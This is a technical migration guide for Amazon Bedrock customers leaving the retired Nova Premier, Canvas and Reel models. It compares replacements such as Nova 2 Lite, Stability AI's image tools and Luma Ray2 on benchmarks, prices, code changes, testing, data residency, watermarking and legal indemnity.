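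Premier was therefore probably gone by the autumn, at least for customers without a private agreement with Amazon. A company that still had the model's ID in its code could check by running the GetFoundationModel command in Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. An ordinary request to Premier would be a less reliable test, because an error might mean only that the company's account had lost access under the 15-day rule.

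## Moving text and document workloads off Nova Premier

AWS advised Premier customers to consider Nova 2 Lite, a smaller and much cheaper model that had been available to all Bedrock customers since December 2025. It published this advice in *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* on March 18, 2026, five days after Premier became Legacy. The advice was more tentative for Premier than for the other models. AWS called Nova 2 Lite a "direct upgrade" from the first Nova Lite and recommended it outright to Nova Pro users, but told Premier users only to "consider migrating", especially if their applications used software tools.

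AWS also told Premier customers to test Nova 2 Lite with extended thinking, a setting that makes the model reason step by step before it answers. Developers can choose low, medium or high effort. Extended thinking is off by default, so developers who change only the model ID won't get it.

AWS's guide lists a larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once) as one benefit, but Premier customers already had a window of the same size.

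### How the two models scored

AWS's guide repeats the claim in Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 that Nova 2 Lite is better than Premier at solving problems that take several steps, costs a seventh as much and is up to five times as fast. Nova 2 Lite scored higher on 14 of the 16 benchmarks for which the report gives both models' scores. On LongCodeBench, which tests how well a model understands up to a million tokens of code, it scored 84 percent and Premier scored 42 percent.

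Premier scored higher than Nova 2 Lite at reading text in images (61.2 to 56.1 on OCRBench-v2) and at finding buttons and other items on a screen (86.2 to 83.3 on ScreenSpot). But Nova 2 Lite scored higher at extracting key information from documents (62.1 to 54.6 on RealKIE-FCC). Because document work involves both reading text and extracting information, a company that processes scanned forms would need to test Nova 2 Lite on its own scans.

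Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, has scored both models. The table takes those scores from Design for Online's catalogue, specifically *Nova 2.0 Lite (Non-reasoning)* and the entries for low, medium and high effort and for Premier.

| Test | Premier | Nova 2 Lite, thinking off | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 19 | 18 | 24.6 | 29.7 | 34.5 |
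| Reasoning over long documents | 30% | 17.7% | 52% | 58.3% | 55.3% |
| Customer service with software tools | 38.3% | 62% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 72.8% |
| Following instructions | 36.2% | 40.5% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Programming | 31.7% | 34.6% | 46.9% | 66.3% | 71.1% |

With thinking off, Nova 2 Lite was about as good as Premier overall and much better at using tools, but clearly worse at reasoning over long documents. A law firm that used Premier to compare long contracts could have changed the model ID, seen no errors and got worse answers. With thinking on at low effort, Nova 2 Lite did much better than Premier at reasoning over long documents. High effort, the most expensive setting, did slightly worse than medium on both long documents and customer service.

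The overall index is useful only for comparing models on the same version of the test. *Amazon Steps Forward* gives Premier a score of 32 on the late 2025 version. Opper's *Nova 2.0 Lite* gives it 9.2 on another version with a different scale, where Nova 2 Lite was still ahead with 13.4.

The speed claim is less well supported. Design for Online lists Premier at 68 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis' *Nova 2.0 Lite* gives 153 for its successor, Nova 2 Lite, at high effort, a little over twice as fast. But Nova 2 Lite has to finish thinking before it answers. The wait was about 20 seconds at high effort, 9 at low effort and under 2 with thinking off. At these rates, Premier would finish a 300-token reply, about the length of a short email, in 5 seconds. Nova 2 Lite would need 4 seconds with thinking off, 11 at low effort and 22 at high effort. The delay hardly matters for documents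 processed overnight, but a customer waiting in a chat window would notice it.

### Limits, inputs and Regions

The specifications below come from AWS's model card for Premier and from two versions of AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* card.

| | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | 25,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text, images, video |
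| Output | Text | Text |
| Knowledge cutoff | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Regions a customer can call it from | 3, all in the US | 26 worldwide |
| Processing in a single Region | No | No |
| Routing within one geography | US | US and Canada, EU, Japan |
| Worldwide routing | No | Yes |
| EOL | September 14, 2026 | No date set; not before December 2, 2026 |

An application that fitted within Premier's limits would also fit within Nova 2 Lite's. Nova 2 Lite's longer maximum output would help with jobs such as translating a manual, which a developer might have had to split into parts for Premier.

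AWS's six-month Legacy period applies in addition to the earliest EOL date, which looks close for a customer who moved in September. A customer who moved to Nova 2 Lite on September 14, before any Legacy notice, could therefore count on the model until at least mid-March 2027.

Nova 2 Lite's model card lists several Bedrock features as unsupported, including Agents, Knowledge Bases, Flows, prompt management and structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format). A company that used Premier through one of these would have to rebuild that part of its application or choose another model.

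### What the move does to the monthly bill

Premier cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens on September 8, 2026, according to guptadeepak.com's *Nova Premier*. AWS's guide lists Nova 2 Lite at $0.30 and $2.50. Suppose a company sends 100 million tokens a month and gets 20 million back. Extended thinking would add to the billed output, because AWS charges for reasoning tokens even though customers can't read them. The last row assumes that extended thinking triples the output.

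| Model | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 20 million | $250 | $250 | $500 |
| Nova 2 Lite, thinking off | 20 million | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| Nova 2 Lite, thinking on | 60 million | $30 | $150 | $180 |

Without extended thinking, the company pays about a sixth of its old bill, close to AWS's claim of a seventh. The saving depends on the mix of tokens, because input tokens cost less than an eighth of their old price and output tokens cost a fifth. The bill falls to a seventh when the company sends 12.5 input tokens for each output token it receives, which is plausible for summarising long documents.

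If thinking triples the output, the company still saves nearly two-thirds. Output would have to rise more than ninefold, to 188 million tokens, before Nova 2 Lite cost as much as Premier. For most companies, price was no reason to leave thinking off. They could measure how much thinking increased their own output by running a sample of requests with and without it and comparing the token counts.

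### Changing the application

A developer first has to find every use of Premier's model ID, with and without the "us." prefix. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied thousands of code changes that replaced OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in open-source projects. In 94 percent of the changes, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name directly into it. In 26 percent, they had to change the name in three or more files. A search should therefore include test scripts and scheduled jobs as well as the main application.

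The change itself is short. Here is a Converse call in Python before and after, with thinking at medium effort:

```python
# Before
response = client.converse(
    modelId="us.amazon.nova-premier-v1:0",
    messages=messages,
    inferenceConfig={"maxTokens": 1024, "temperature": 0.2},
)

# After
response = client.converse(
    modelId="us.amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0",
    messages=messages,
    inferenceConfig={"maxTokens": 10000, "temperature": 0.2},
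    additionalModelRequestFields={
        "reasoningConfig": {
            "type": "enabled",
            "maxReasoningEffort": "medium",
        }
    },
)
```

The second call has a higher output limit (maxTokens) because AWS uses 10,000 in its medium-effort example. To run Nova 2 Lite without thinking, a developer would leave out the last block and could keep the old limit.

Extended thinking can break code that worked with Premier, even when the request is correct, because the reply then has a reasoning block, whose text AWS hides, before the answer. A program that reads only the first block will miss the answer, so AWS's example looks for the first block that contains text.

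At high effort, Bedrock rejects any request that sets maxTokens, temperature, topP or topK, so the developer has to remove the whole inferenceConfig line. (The last three settings control how much the model's wording varies.) Without maxTokens, a developer can't cap the cost of a request in the usual way, but at Nova 2 Lite's prices even an output of the maximum length would cost only about 16 cents.

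Long reasoning can also cause requests to time out. AWS's Python library times out after 60 seconds by default, but a request with extended thinking can take up to an hour, so AWS recommends raising the limit to 3,600 seconds. For a customer-facing chat, lowering the reasoning effort would be more sensible.

The account also needs access to Nova 2 Lite, which, according to AWS's checklist, customers request in the Bedrock console for each Region. The model's built-in web search and code interpreter need a separate permission, InvokeTool, but an application that only replaces Premier doesn't need these tools. Applications that send whole documents, such as PDFs, must use Converse because Invoke does not accept them.

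### Testing on saved prompts

AWS recommends comparing the models on prompts and expected answers that represent the customer's real traffic. Customers had to collect Premier's answers before September 14, since they could not produce new ones afterwards. An insurer might save several hundred claims with Premier's summary of each, including difficult ones such as those with illegible pages or contradictory dates.

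Software can check some results, such as whether a reply has the right format or an invoice total is correct. Summaries and free-text answers are harder to judge. For these, AWS suggests using another model as a judge and having people check the high-stakes cases. It names Bedrock's Model Evaluation tool for this, but AWS's model card for Nova 2 Lite lists the tool as unsupported, so customers should try it before relying on it.

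Automated judges can be badly wrong. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff. Three people graded 146 answers by hand, and the researchers compared their grades with the automated scores. On Verint's own test questions, a widely used correctness measure accepted 69 percent of the wrong answers. The team's own measure, which checked each answer against the full source text, accepted 38 percent.

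Verint kept using automated scoring but corrected for its error rate. The team used the hand-graded answers to estimate how often the judge was wrong, then calculated a range for the true difference between two models. The team rejected a new model if the range showed it could be worse than the old one. A smaller company could more simply have someone who knows the work read a hundred pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which.

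Verint also counted how often each model gave a "don't know" response. This is worth copying because a new model can appear more accurate simply by answering fewer of the difficult questions.

### AWS's prompt optimisation tool

Customers may have to rewrite their prompts, the instructions they send with each request, because wording that suits one model can work less well with another. On May 14, 2026, four months before Premier's EOL date, AWS introduced a tool for this. According to *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026), a customer can select the current model as a baseline and compare it with up to four others.

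Customers give Bedrock's prompt optimization and migration tool their prompt templates, sample inputs and a way to score the answers, and can add correct answers. AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock introduces new advanced prompt optimization and migration tool* (2026) lists three ways to score answers: the customer's own code, a model acting as judge, or criteria in plain language. The tool repeatedly rewrites each prompt, runs it and scores the results. It then returns the original and final prompts with their scores, estimated costs and response times. It also accepts images and PDFs, so it suits document work. Customers pay for the tokens the tool uses.

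In *Migrate your prompts to new models and optimize them on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS promotes the tool as a replacement for days of manual work. The evidence for earlier methods is mixed. AWS reported in *Improve Amazon Nova migration performance with data-aware prompt optimization* (2025) that optimising prompts for Nova had raised accuracy on a summarising task from 77.75 to 87.75 percent. When Verint used Bedrock's older optimiser to adapt its prompt to Nova 2 Lite, the new prompt did about 2.5 percentage points better on Verint's own questions, which could have been chance, and 3.3 points worse on a public test.

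Verint's experiment used an older optimiser, apparently the one that AWS's *Optimize and migrate prompts in Amazon Bedrock* now calls simple optimisation, a quick rewrite of one short prompt. The experiment does not cover the tool AWS released in May, which works from examples and repeated scoring. Verint's original prompt, written for Claude, worked well on several other models without changes. Customers should therefore test their existing prompt first and optimise it only if the results are poor. They should also keep some test cases out of the optimiser, since a prompt can improve on the examples it was tuned on and do worse on others.

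### Shifting traffic and keeping a fallback

AWS recommends moving live traffic in stages once the tests look good. In shadow testing, the application sends each request to both models but shows users only the old model's answer. The company pays for both, but it may find problems that its saved prompts missed before they affect users. Next, it can send a small share of users to the new model and compare results such as complaints or completed orders. If the new model does well, the company raises the share until all the traffic has moved.

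The application should store the model ID in a setting, so that staff can switch back without releasing new software. Until September 14, the natural fallback was Premier itself, as long as the account stayed active under the 15-day rule. After that date, the company needed a second model it had already tested. An Anthropic or Qwen model would be a better backup than another Nova model, because a problem with one provider's models would be less likely to affect both the main model and the backup.

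A fallback can also hide a failure. Kim's study describes programs that caught the error from a retired model and carried on with an empty result or a standard apology. One of them, an application for identifying dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A company should therefore set an alarm for failed model calls as well as check that the application still responds.

### Fine-tuned models and distillation

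A company can't transfer its fine-tuning to Nova 2 Lite, because the training changed the parameters of one particular model. According to AWS's launch announcement, it can train Nova 2 Lite on its original examples, using Bedrock or SageMaker, AWS's service for building models. In Kim's study, projects that relied only on prompts added a median of 6 lines of code, while those with fine-tuned models added 693, although the second figure comes from only 62 code changes.

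Customers could use Nova Premier to distill custom versions of Nova Pro, Lite and Micro, according to Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model*. When Premier was retired, they kept their distilled models but lost the teacher model. A retailer that used a distilled model to handle returns, for instance, would need another teacher model to retrain it when its returns policy changed.

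Amazon intended Nova 2 Pro to replace Nova Premier as a teacher model, but it was still in preview. A company that trained a small model once or twice a year had little reason to pay Nova Forge's yearly fee to use it. It could instead generate new training examples with a strong model from another provider, if that provider's terms allowed it, or have its own staff write them.

Many of these companies may no longer have needed distillation. Companies usually distilled because Premier was too expensive for everyday traffic, but Nova 2 Lite beat Premier on most tests and cost less than even the ordinary version of Nova Pro, which was priced at $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. A customer with a distilled version of Pro should try ordinary Nova 2 Lite before paying to train anything.

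### Data that must stay in one geography

US customers can make the move without changing where Amazon processes their data. Requests to us.amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0 from Northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon stay within those three Regions, as they did with Premier. Requests to the global ID, which starts with "global.", can go to Regions around the world, so a hospital whose contracts require processing in the United States must check the prefix as well as the model name.

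In its guide, AWS tells customers outside the US to use the global prefix. This could mislead European customers, because Nova 2 Lite also has an "eu." ID that keeps requests within six Regions, in Germany, Sweden, Italy, Spain, Ireland and France. A European company that used Premier in the US could use this ID to move its processing into the EU.

Nova 2 Lite does not meet some data residency requirements. It cannot keep data within a single European country, and requests from Canada can go to the United States. London, Mumbai, Singapore and Sydney have only worldwide routing. Customers in Japan can keep requests in the country by using the "jp." ID, which routes only to Tokyo and Osaka.

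### Models from other companies

Premier customers could also stay on Bedrock and move to another company's model. The Converse format makes this fairly easy, although settings such as reasoningConfig are specific to Nova. Verint tested several Bedrock models on the same job, so its results are a useful guide to the trade-offs. The table shows the five models that passed Verint's checks, with the estimated change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku.

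| Model | Price level | Can process files | Verint's own questions | Public test (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 4.5 | High | Yes | +12.8 points | +8.2 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | High | Yes | +5.6 points | +6.8 points |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Middle | Yes | +4.9 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Low | No | +9.8 points | +6.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Middle | No | +9.1 points | +5.6 points |

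Nova 2 Lite had the smallest estimated gain of the five on both tests, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is not firm. Verint chose the cheap Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for requests that included files. A Premier customer with both plain text and documents could have split the work the same way, but would have had to maintain two models. OpenAI's two open-weight models failed an earlier check because they did not consistently produce the XML format that Verint's software required. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.

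Open-weight models such as Qwen3 offer some protection against another retirement because customers can run them outside Bedrock, but doing so requires hardware and staff. On Bedrock, they are no safer than other models, as DeepSeek-R1's move to Legacy in September showed.

Anthropic had much stronger models for the hardest work. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite*, Opus 5 scored 63 on the overall index and Nova 2 Lite scored 21, but Opus 5 was slower, at 52 tokens per second compared with 163. For the traffic in the billing example, Claude Sonnet 5 would cost $600 a month, a little more than Premier and more than seven times as much as Nova 2 Lite with thinking off. The extra cost could be worth it for contract analysis, where one mistake is expensive, but probably not for sorting routine email.

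OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became available on Bedrock only six days before Premier's end-of-life date, and Amazon's new model, Ergo, came out after that date. A customer who preferred either model would still have needed an interim replacement for Premier.

### Documented migrations

No company appears to have published an account of moving from Premier to another model, or of an outage caused by Premier's retirement. The closest detailed case is Verint's migration, which started from Claude 3 Haiku. AWS's guide also cites two users of Nova 2 Lite. Siemens reported that its search system cost 70 percent less than with its previous model, and the security company Trellix reported a 39 percent improvement in accuracy at classifying threats. AWS does not say that either had used Premier.

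Some customers may not have moved in time, despite the lack of reports. Kim's study excludes Amazon's models, but it covers four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, nearly the same as Premier's. Between 59 and 97 percent of the code changes for those retirements came after the shutdown date. The figures come from public GitHub projects, and some of these are probably hobby projects or not in regular use, so companies with paying customers may well have done better. A late change also doesn't always mean that something had failed. Two researchers read a sample of late changes across all three providers and classed 40 percent of the genuine migrations as repairs to a live application.

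## Replacing Canvas for images and Reel for video

AWS did not name a successor to Nova Canvas or Nova Reel. Customers could move most image work on Bedrock to models from Stability AI, and short videos to Luma AI's Ray2. Bedrock had no direct replacement for Canvas's virtual try-on or Reel's longer, multi-shot videos.

Since September 30, requests to Reel have returned the error "This model version has reached the end of its life". AWS's *Nova Reel* refers customers who get this error to the general list of Bedrock models. On November 5 that list still included Canvas and Reel, so a customer who followed the advice could have picked a model that no longer worked.

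### Why no Amazon model could take over

Nova 2 Lite, which AWS suggested to Premier customers, accepts images and video but produces only text, according to AWS. It can only help with tasks such as describing a product photograph or writing a prompt for an image model. Nova 2 Omni could produce images, but Amazon offered it only as a preview. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, accepts and produces only text, according to LLMBase's *Amazon AI Models*. eWEEK pointed out that Nova Forge and Nova Act, which Amazon was reportedly still developing, serve other purposes.

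Amazon's older image model, Titan Image Generator G1 v2, was not an alternative because its EOL date was June 30, 2026. AWS had moved Canvas to Legacy status exactly three months after Titan. Companies that promptly switched from Titan to Canvas therefore had to switch again by the end of September, while those that waited until April and had never used Canvas could not switch to it.

After September 30, Bedrock had no generally available Amazon model for generating images or video. Apart from Canvas and Reel, the Amazon models on the November list handle text or speech, or convert material into numbers for search.

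### What applications used Canvas and Reel for

Canvas could make a picture from a written description alone, but customers could also guide it by choosing a preset style or giving one to ten colour codes for the palette. They could supply up to five existing images as well, and AWS says the new picture would reflect their style, colours and subject.

For editing, Canvas offered inpainting, which replaces an area inside a picture, and outpainting, which keeps one part and generates new surroundings for it. A shop could photograph a lamp on a workbench and use outpainting to show it in a living room. Both functions need a mask, an image that marks which pixels to change, and Canvas could generate the mask automatically. A separate function removed the background and left only the subject.

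Virtual try-on in Canvas took a source image, such as a photo of a person or a room, and a reference image of a product, and put the product into the source image. An AWS blog post uses it to add an AWS-branded hoodie to a photo of the post's author, and an example in the AWS user guide replaces a grey couch in a room with an orange one. Furniture shops as well as clothing shops could therefore have depended on this function.

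Reel 1.0 made six-second clips, while Reel 1.1 could make videos of up to two minutes in six-second steps, according to AWS's *Generating videos with Amazon Nova Reel*. Version 1.1 could also combine several shots in one video, using either a single description of up to 4,000 characters or a separate prompt of up to 512 characters for each shot. Both versions worked only through background jobs like the one in Poccia's script. AWS suggested the model for advertising, branding, product design and social media.

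### Image models on Bedrock

Stability AI supplied all the other dedicated image models on Bedrock in November. There were sixteen, of which three generate pictures from text and thirteen edit or enlarge existing ones. AWS's *Stability AI models* describes the three generators this way:

- Stable Image Core is fast and cheap. AWS gives the example of an online retailer that makes product images for new arrivals.
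- Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is for producing many high-quality images, as in a marketing campaign or a video game.
- Stable Image Ultra makes photorealistic pictures for luxury brands and magazine spreads.

Stable Image Core is the obvious model for most former Canvas users to test first. CloudPrice, a price comparison site, lists it at 4 cents an image on Bedrock and 3 cents directly from Stability AI. A company that makes 50,000 images a month would pay $2,000 on Bedrock or $1,500 through Stability AI. For many companies, saving $500 a month would not justify adding a new supplier.

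The thirteen tools cover most of Canvas's editing functions. They can fill in part of a picture, erase or replace an object, remove a background, extend a picture past its edges, or turn a sketch into a finished image. According to AWS's *Stability AI Image Services*, a customer who subscribes to any of the editing or control tools gets access to all thirteen. Three enlarge images, which could help a shop reuse small pictures it had made with Canvas.

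Location could be a problem for customers outside the United States. Canvas ran in Ireland and Tokyo as well as Northern Virginia. AWS's *Stability AI Image Services now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) lists only Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon for the editing tools, and the model IDs in AWS's current sample code start with "us.". A European company that processed its images in Ireland would apparently have to send them to the United States or leave Bedrock. AWS can change where it offers a model, so the company would need to check what is available in Ireland before deciding.

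On November 4, neither Ray2 nor any of the sixteen models was on the AWS list of models with a scheduled EOL date. These models come under Bedrock's older policy, which requires at least six months' notice, so customers could expect to keep them until at least early May 2027. However, AWS is withdrawing support for Stability AI models other than the ones it now lists, so a developer who copies a model ID from an old tutorial may choose one that will soon be unavailable.

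### Video on Bedrock

Luma AI's Ray2 was the only other video generator on the November list. It came to Bedrock in January 2025 and at first could generate video only from text. Six months later, AWS added support for animating still images (*Image-to-video generation support for Luma AI's Ray2 now in Amazon Bedrock*, 2025). The table compares Ray2 with the later version of Reel, using AWS's documentation for both and, for Ray2's limits, AWS's *Luma AI models*.

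| | Nova Reel 1.1 | Luma Ray2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 seconds to 2 minutes | 5 or 9 seconds |
| Several shots in one job | Yes | No setting for this |
| Resolution | 1280 by 720 pixels | 540p or 720p |
| Picture shape | 16:9 | 7 options, including square and vertical |
| Guiding images | First frame | First frame, last frame or both |
| Longest prompt | 512 characters, or 4,000 for automatic multi-shot | 5,000 characters |
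| Region | Northern Virginia | Oregon |

Ray2 suits a company that makes short clips for phones, because the model can produce vertical video. It is less suitable when a clip must be an exact length. For a six-second advertisement, the company would have to make a nine-second clip and trim it.

A two-minute video would take 14 nine-second clips, which the company would then have to join. A developer could use the last frame of each clip as the first frame of the next to make them flow together, but then the jobs must run one after another. AWS says a nine-second clip typically takes four to eight minutes to generate, so the whole video would take roughly one to two hours this way. If a designer prepared the first and last frames of every clip in advance, the jobs could run at the same time.

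AWS advises customers whose Ray2 jobs fail to check that the storage bucket (the folder-like container that receives the video file) is in the same Region as the Bedrock service. A Reel customer with a bucket in Northern Virginia would have to create another in Oregon and change any program that collects finished videos from the old one.

Price may be the bigger obstacle. The two customer reviews of Ray2 on AWS Marketplace, AWS's online shop for other companies' software, both criticize its price. In February 2025, one reviewer called the model "hugely overpriced". In June 2025, the other praised its realistic human characters but said they would use it much more if it cost less. These reviews are weak evidence about prices in late 2026, but a company that used Reel heavily should work out the cost of a normal month's clips before it rewrites anything.

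### Example: a retailer's product pictures

Suppose a clothing shop that wants to stay on Bedrock used Canvas to put products on seasonal backgrounds and show garments on models. The table shows how each function would carry over.

| Function in Canvas | Replacement on Bedrock | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make a picture from text | Stable Image Core | One model |
| Remove a background | Remove Background | One tool |
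| Put a product on a new background | Remove Background, then Inpaint | Two tools |
| Replace an object in a photo | Search and Replace | One tool |
| Extend a picture past its edges | Outpaint | One tool |
| Apply a preset style | The style setting in several tools, with 17 choices | Similar, but with different styles |
| Make variations of existing pictures | Style Guide, Style Transfer or Control Structure | Several tools, depending on what should stay the same |
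| Match a palette by colour code | Colours described in words | Partial |
| Put a particular garment on a model | None | None |

A developer who matches functions by name could choose the wrong replacement for the shop's background work. In Canvas, outpainting could replace everything behind a product. Stability AI's Outpaint only adds a chosen number of pixels to the left, right, top or bottom of the picture, so a dress photographed in a warehouse would keep its warehouse background.

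Inpaint can do the job, but the shop must make two requests for each picture instead of one. It first sends its photo to Remove Background and saves the result in a format that allows transparency, such as PNG. It then sends that file to Inpaint with a prompt such as "a sunlit beach in summer". Without a separate mask, Inpaint fills the transparent pixels and keeps the opaque ones, so the dress stays and the beach appears around it.

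The shop needs to check the product's edges. By default, Inpaint expands the area it may change by five pixels and blurs the border, which helps the new background blend in but could also alter a lace hem or thin strap on clothing. The shop can set the expansion to zero and compare the results.

Stability AI's editing tools accept images of up to about 9.4 million pixels, compared with 4.1 million for Canvas. But they reject images whose longer side is more than two and a half times the shorter one. A shop with very wide banners would have to crop them or build them in parts.

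Exact colours are harder to carry over. Search and Recolor takes a description in words and has no field for colour codes. In AWS's example, the prompt asks for a "pink jacket", but AWS describes the resulting jacket as purple. A shop that sells the same shirt in coral and salmon could show customers the wrong product. Ordinary photo-editing software would be safer when the colour must be exact.

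Virtual try-on has no equivalent. Search and Replace can change a woman's sweater into a jacket, but it generates the jacket from a written prompt, and the shop needs to show its own jacket, with the right buttons and pockets. Style Transfer doesn't solve this either, because it copies the look of one picture onto another. The shop would have to use a service outside Bedrock, photograph its clothes on people again, or drop the feature.

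If the shop had only one developer, it would do best to move the background work first, since that affects every new product, and to turn off try-on until it had tested another supplier. Going without try-on would do less harm than showing customers a garment that differs from the one they will receive.

### What changes besides the model ID

Canvas used the Invoke style of call, and so do Stability AI's tools, but the body of the request is different. These are the bodies for making a picture from text, based on AWS's *Nova Canvas* and AWS's *Stable Image Ultra request and response*:

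```python
# Nova Canvas
{
    "taskType": "TEXT_IMAGE",
    "textToImageParams": {"text": "A brass lamp on a desk"},
    "imageGenerationConfig": {
        "numberOfImages": 1,
        "height": 1024,
        "width": 1024,
    },
}

# Stable Image Ultra
{"prompt": "A brass lamp on a desk"}
```

Canvas was a single model that handled every task, and the taskType field specified which task to run. Stability AI's editing tools each have their own model ID, so an application that offered five Canvas functions may need five or more IDs, and its permissions and monitoring must cover all of them.

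The code that reads the reply needs fewer changes, because both companies' models return a list of encoded pictures called "images". Stability AI's tools also return a field called finish_reasons, which is null if the request succeeded but may indicate that a filter blocked the prompt, the original picture or the finished one. Programs written for Canvas won't check this field, so developers should add a check before the program saves a picture. The new filter might block photographs that Canvas accepted, such as a swimwear shop's product photos.

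For Ray2, the outer part of the request, a StartAsyncInvoke call with a storage location, stays the same as for Reel. The developer replaces the model ID and the settings inside the request:

```python
"modelInput": {
    "prompt": "A red kettle on a kitchen table, steam rising",
    "duration": "9s",
    "resolution": "720p",
    "aspect_ratio": "9:16",
}
```

Customers may also need to revise their prompts. Stability AI's tools let customers put a number after a word to give it more or less weight, as in "(green:1.8)", and AWS recommends strong, descriptive prompts that name colours and subjects. Customers who listed unwanted things in Canvas's negativeText field can move that text to Stability AI's negative_prompt field. Ray2's documented request has no such field, but its longer prompt limit leaves room to describe a scene that a Reel customer had to fit into 512 characters.

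Another company's model will not reproduce Canvas's look, even with a good prompt. Many image models accept a seed, a number that makes the model repeat a result, but a Canvas seed will not reproduce the same picture in another company's model. A shop with 5,000 Canvas pictures on its website would probably see a difference in lighting and colour when it added pictures from a new model. It could use some of its best old pictures as references in Style Guide, or switch one product category at a time so that pictures on the same page match. The shop's copies of its old pictures are ordinary files, so Canvas's retirement does not affect them.

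### Watermarks and later checks

Companies sometimes have to show that a picture or video came from AI, for example when an advertising client or news editor asks. Canvas and Reel marked their output automatically. *What Is Amazon Nova Canvas?*, by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, describes Canvas's mark as invisible. Reel 1.1 also attached Content Credentials, a record in the file's metadata of how the video was made.

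Anyone can check Content Credentials with the public tool Content Credentials Verify. The tool does not send a request to Reel, so it should still work on old videos now that the model has been retired. But the record disappears if the metadata is removed, and resizing or converting a file can remove it. A company should keep the original files from its storage bucket as well as the versions it published.

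An invisible watermark, by contrast, is part of the picture, and checking it requires a detector that recognises that particular mark. AWS doesn't mention watermarks on its retirement page for Reel, or promise there that such a detector will remain available. Customers with a legal or contractual need to prove where an image came from should therefore keep their own record of each image's date, prompt and model ID.

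The documented requests for Ray2 and for Stability AI's editing tools have no watermark setting, though the providers may still add a watermark automatically. A company whose clients require a watermark should test a sample file and ask the provider. It should also test files that have passed through both the old and new models, because editing an old Canvas image with a new tool might damage the original watermark.

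### Legal protection

MindStudio's guide also lists intellectual property indemnity among Canvas's benefits. Under such an indemnity, the supplier promises to cover certain costs if, for example, a photographer sues a customer for copyright infringement over a generated image. This protection could matter more to a large retailer than a price difference of a cent or two per image.

The same promise may not cover a replacement, even one that is also on Bedrock. AWS's *Luma Ray2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists Luma AI as the seller. A customer's lawyers would therefore need to read Luma's terms, and Stability AI's for images, to check who would pay for a claim, up to what amount and under what conditions. Common conditions include not switching off safety filters and not asking for a picture that imitates a known work.

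The customer's agreement with AWS determines whether AWS's promise still applies to a Canvas picture made before September 30 but published afterwards. A company with thousands of such pictures in use should get the answer in writing, and its record of when it made each one would help in a dispute.

### Options outside Bedrock

For customers leaving Bedrock, the smallest change is to move to SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of models that they run on machines rented from AWS. On May 14, 2026, AWS added FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, a compact image model from the German company Black Forest Labs. AWS's *New models for image generation and text embeddings are now available* (2026) describes it as good at fast generation and at edits that use several reference pictures. It is therefore worth testing for virtual try-on, where a shop could supply photos of a person and a jacket. But AWS does not advertise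 it for that purpose, and it may change how the garment looks.

In August, AWS added a faster decoder for the FLUX.2 models. The decoder, which turns the model's internal result into a visible picture, is about 1.4 times as fast as the standard one, according to AWS's *FLUX.2-small-decoder and gemma-4-12B-it models now available* (2026).

With SageMaker, the shop keeps its AWS contract and bill, and its pictures stay in its AWS account, but it has to choose and manage the machine that runs the model. It typically pays for that machine by the hour, even when nobody is requesting pictures, so SageMaker makes more sense for a steady flow of images than for a few dozen a week.

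Companies willing to leave AWS have more options. Vercel, a web hosting company, sells access to several FLUX models and Google's Imagen 4 without requiring an account with each developer. For video, Runware's *Changelog* describes FLUX 3 Video, which offers resolutions from 720p to 4K. A customer can approve a draft at 720p and finish the same video at 4K, which avoids paying for 4K on rejected drafts.

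Customers who leave Bedrock can still face another model retirement. CloudPrice marks the main Imagen 4 models as deprecated, meaning customers should stop relying on them. Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry, retired Stable Image Core on July 31, 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Stable Image Core*, although Bedrock still offered it in November.

A new supplier also brings work that has nothing to do with picture quality:

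- **Contracts:** The company has to agree on who owns the output, who covers copyright claims and whether the supplier may train on its pictures.
- **Billing:** It gets another invoice, and the spending may not count towards a discount it has negotiated with AWS.
- **Data controls:** It has to set up new access keys and logs, and find out where the supplier processes pictures and how soon it deletes them.

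These checks can be brief for photographs of shoes on a white background. Virtual try-on is more sensitive if shoppers upload photographs of themselves, because those are personal data and the shop might need to change its privacy notice before sending them to a new company. The shop could reduce the risk by offering try-on only with photographs of hired models.

### Products and sample applications affected

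Some businesses sold Canvas and Reel to developers through their own APIs. One was EmpirioLabs, which offers models from several companies. EmpirioLabs' *Amazon Nova Canvas* warned that requests would fail after September 30 and told customers to move to "a successor model", but no Amazon successor existed.

Not every model carried a warning like the one on Canvas. In June 2026, EmpirioLabs' *Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* still offered the video model at 14 cents a second, or $16.80 for two minutes, with no retirement notice beside its specifications. AWS had announced the end date more than two months earlier. A developer who relied on the reseller's page could have started a new project that summer and lost the model within weeks.

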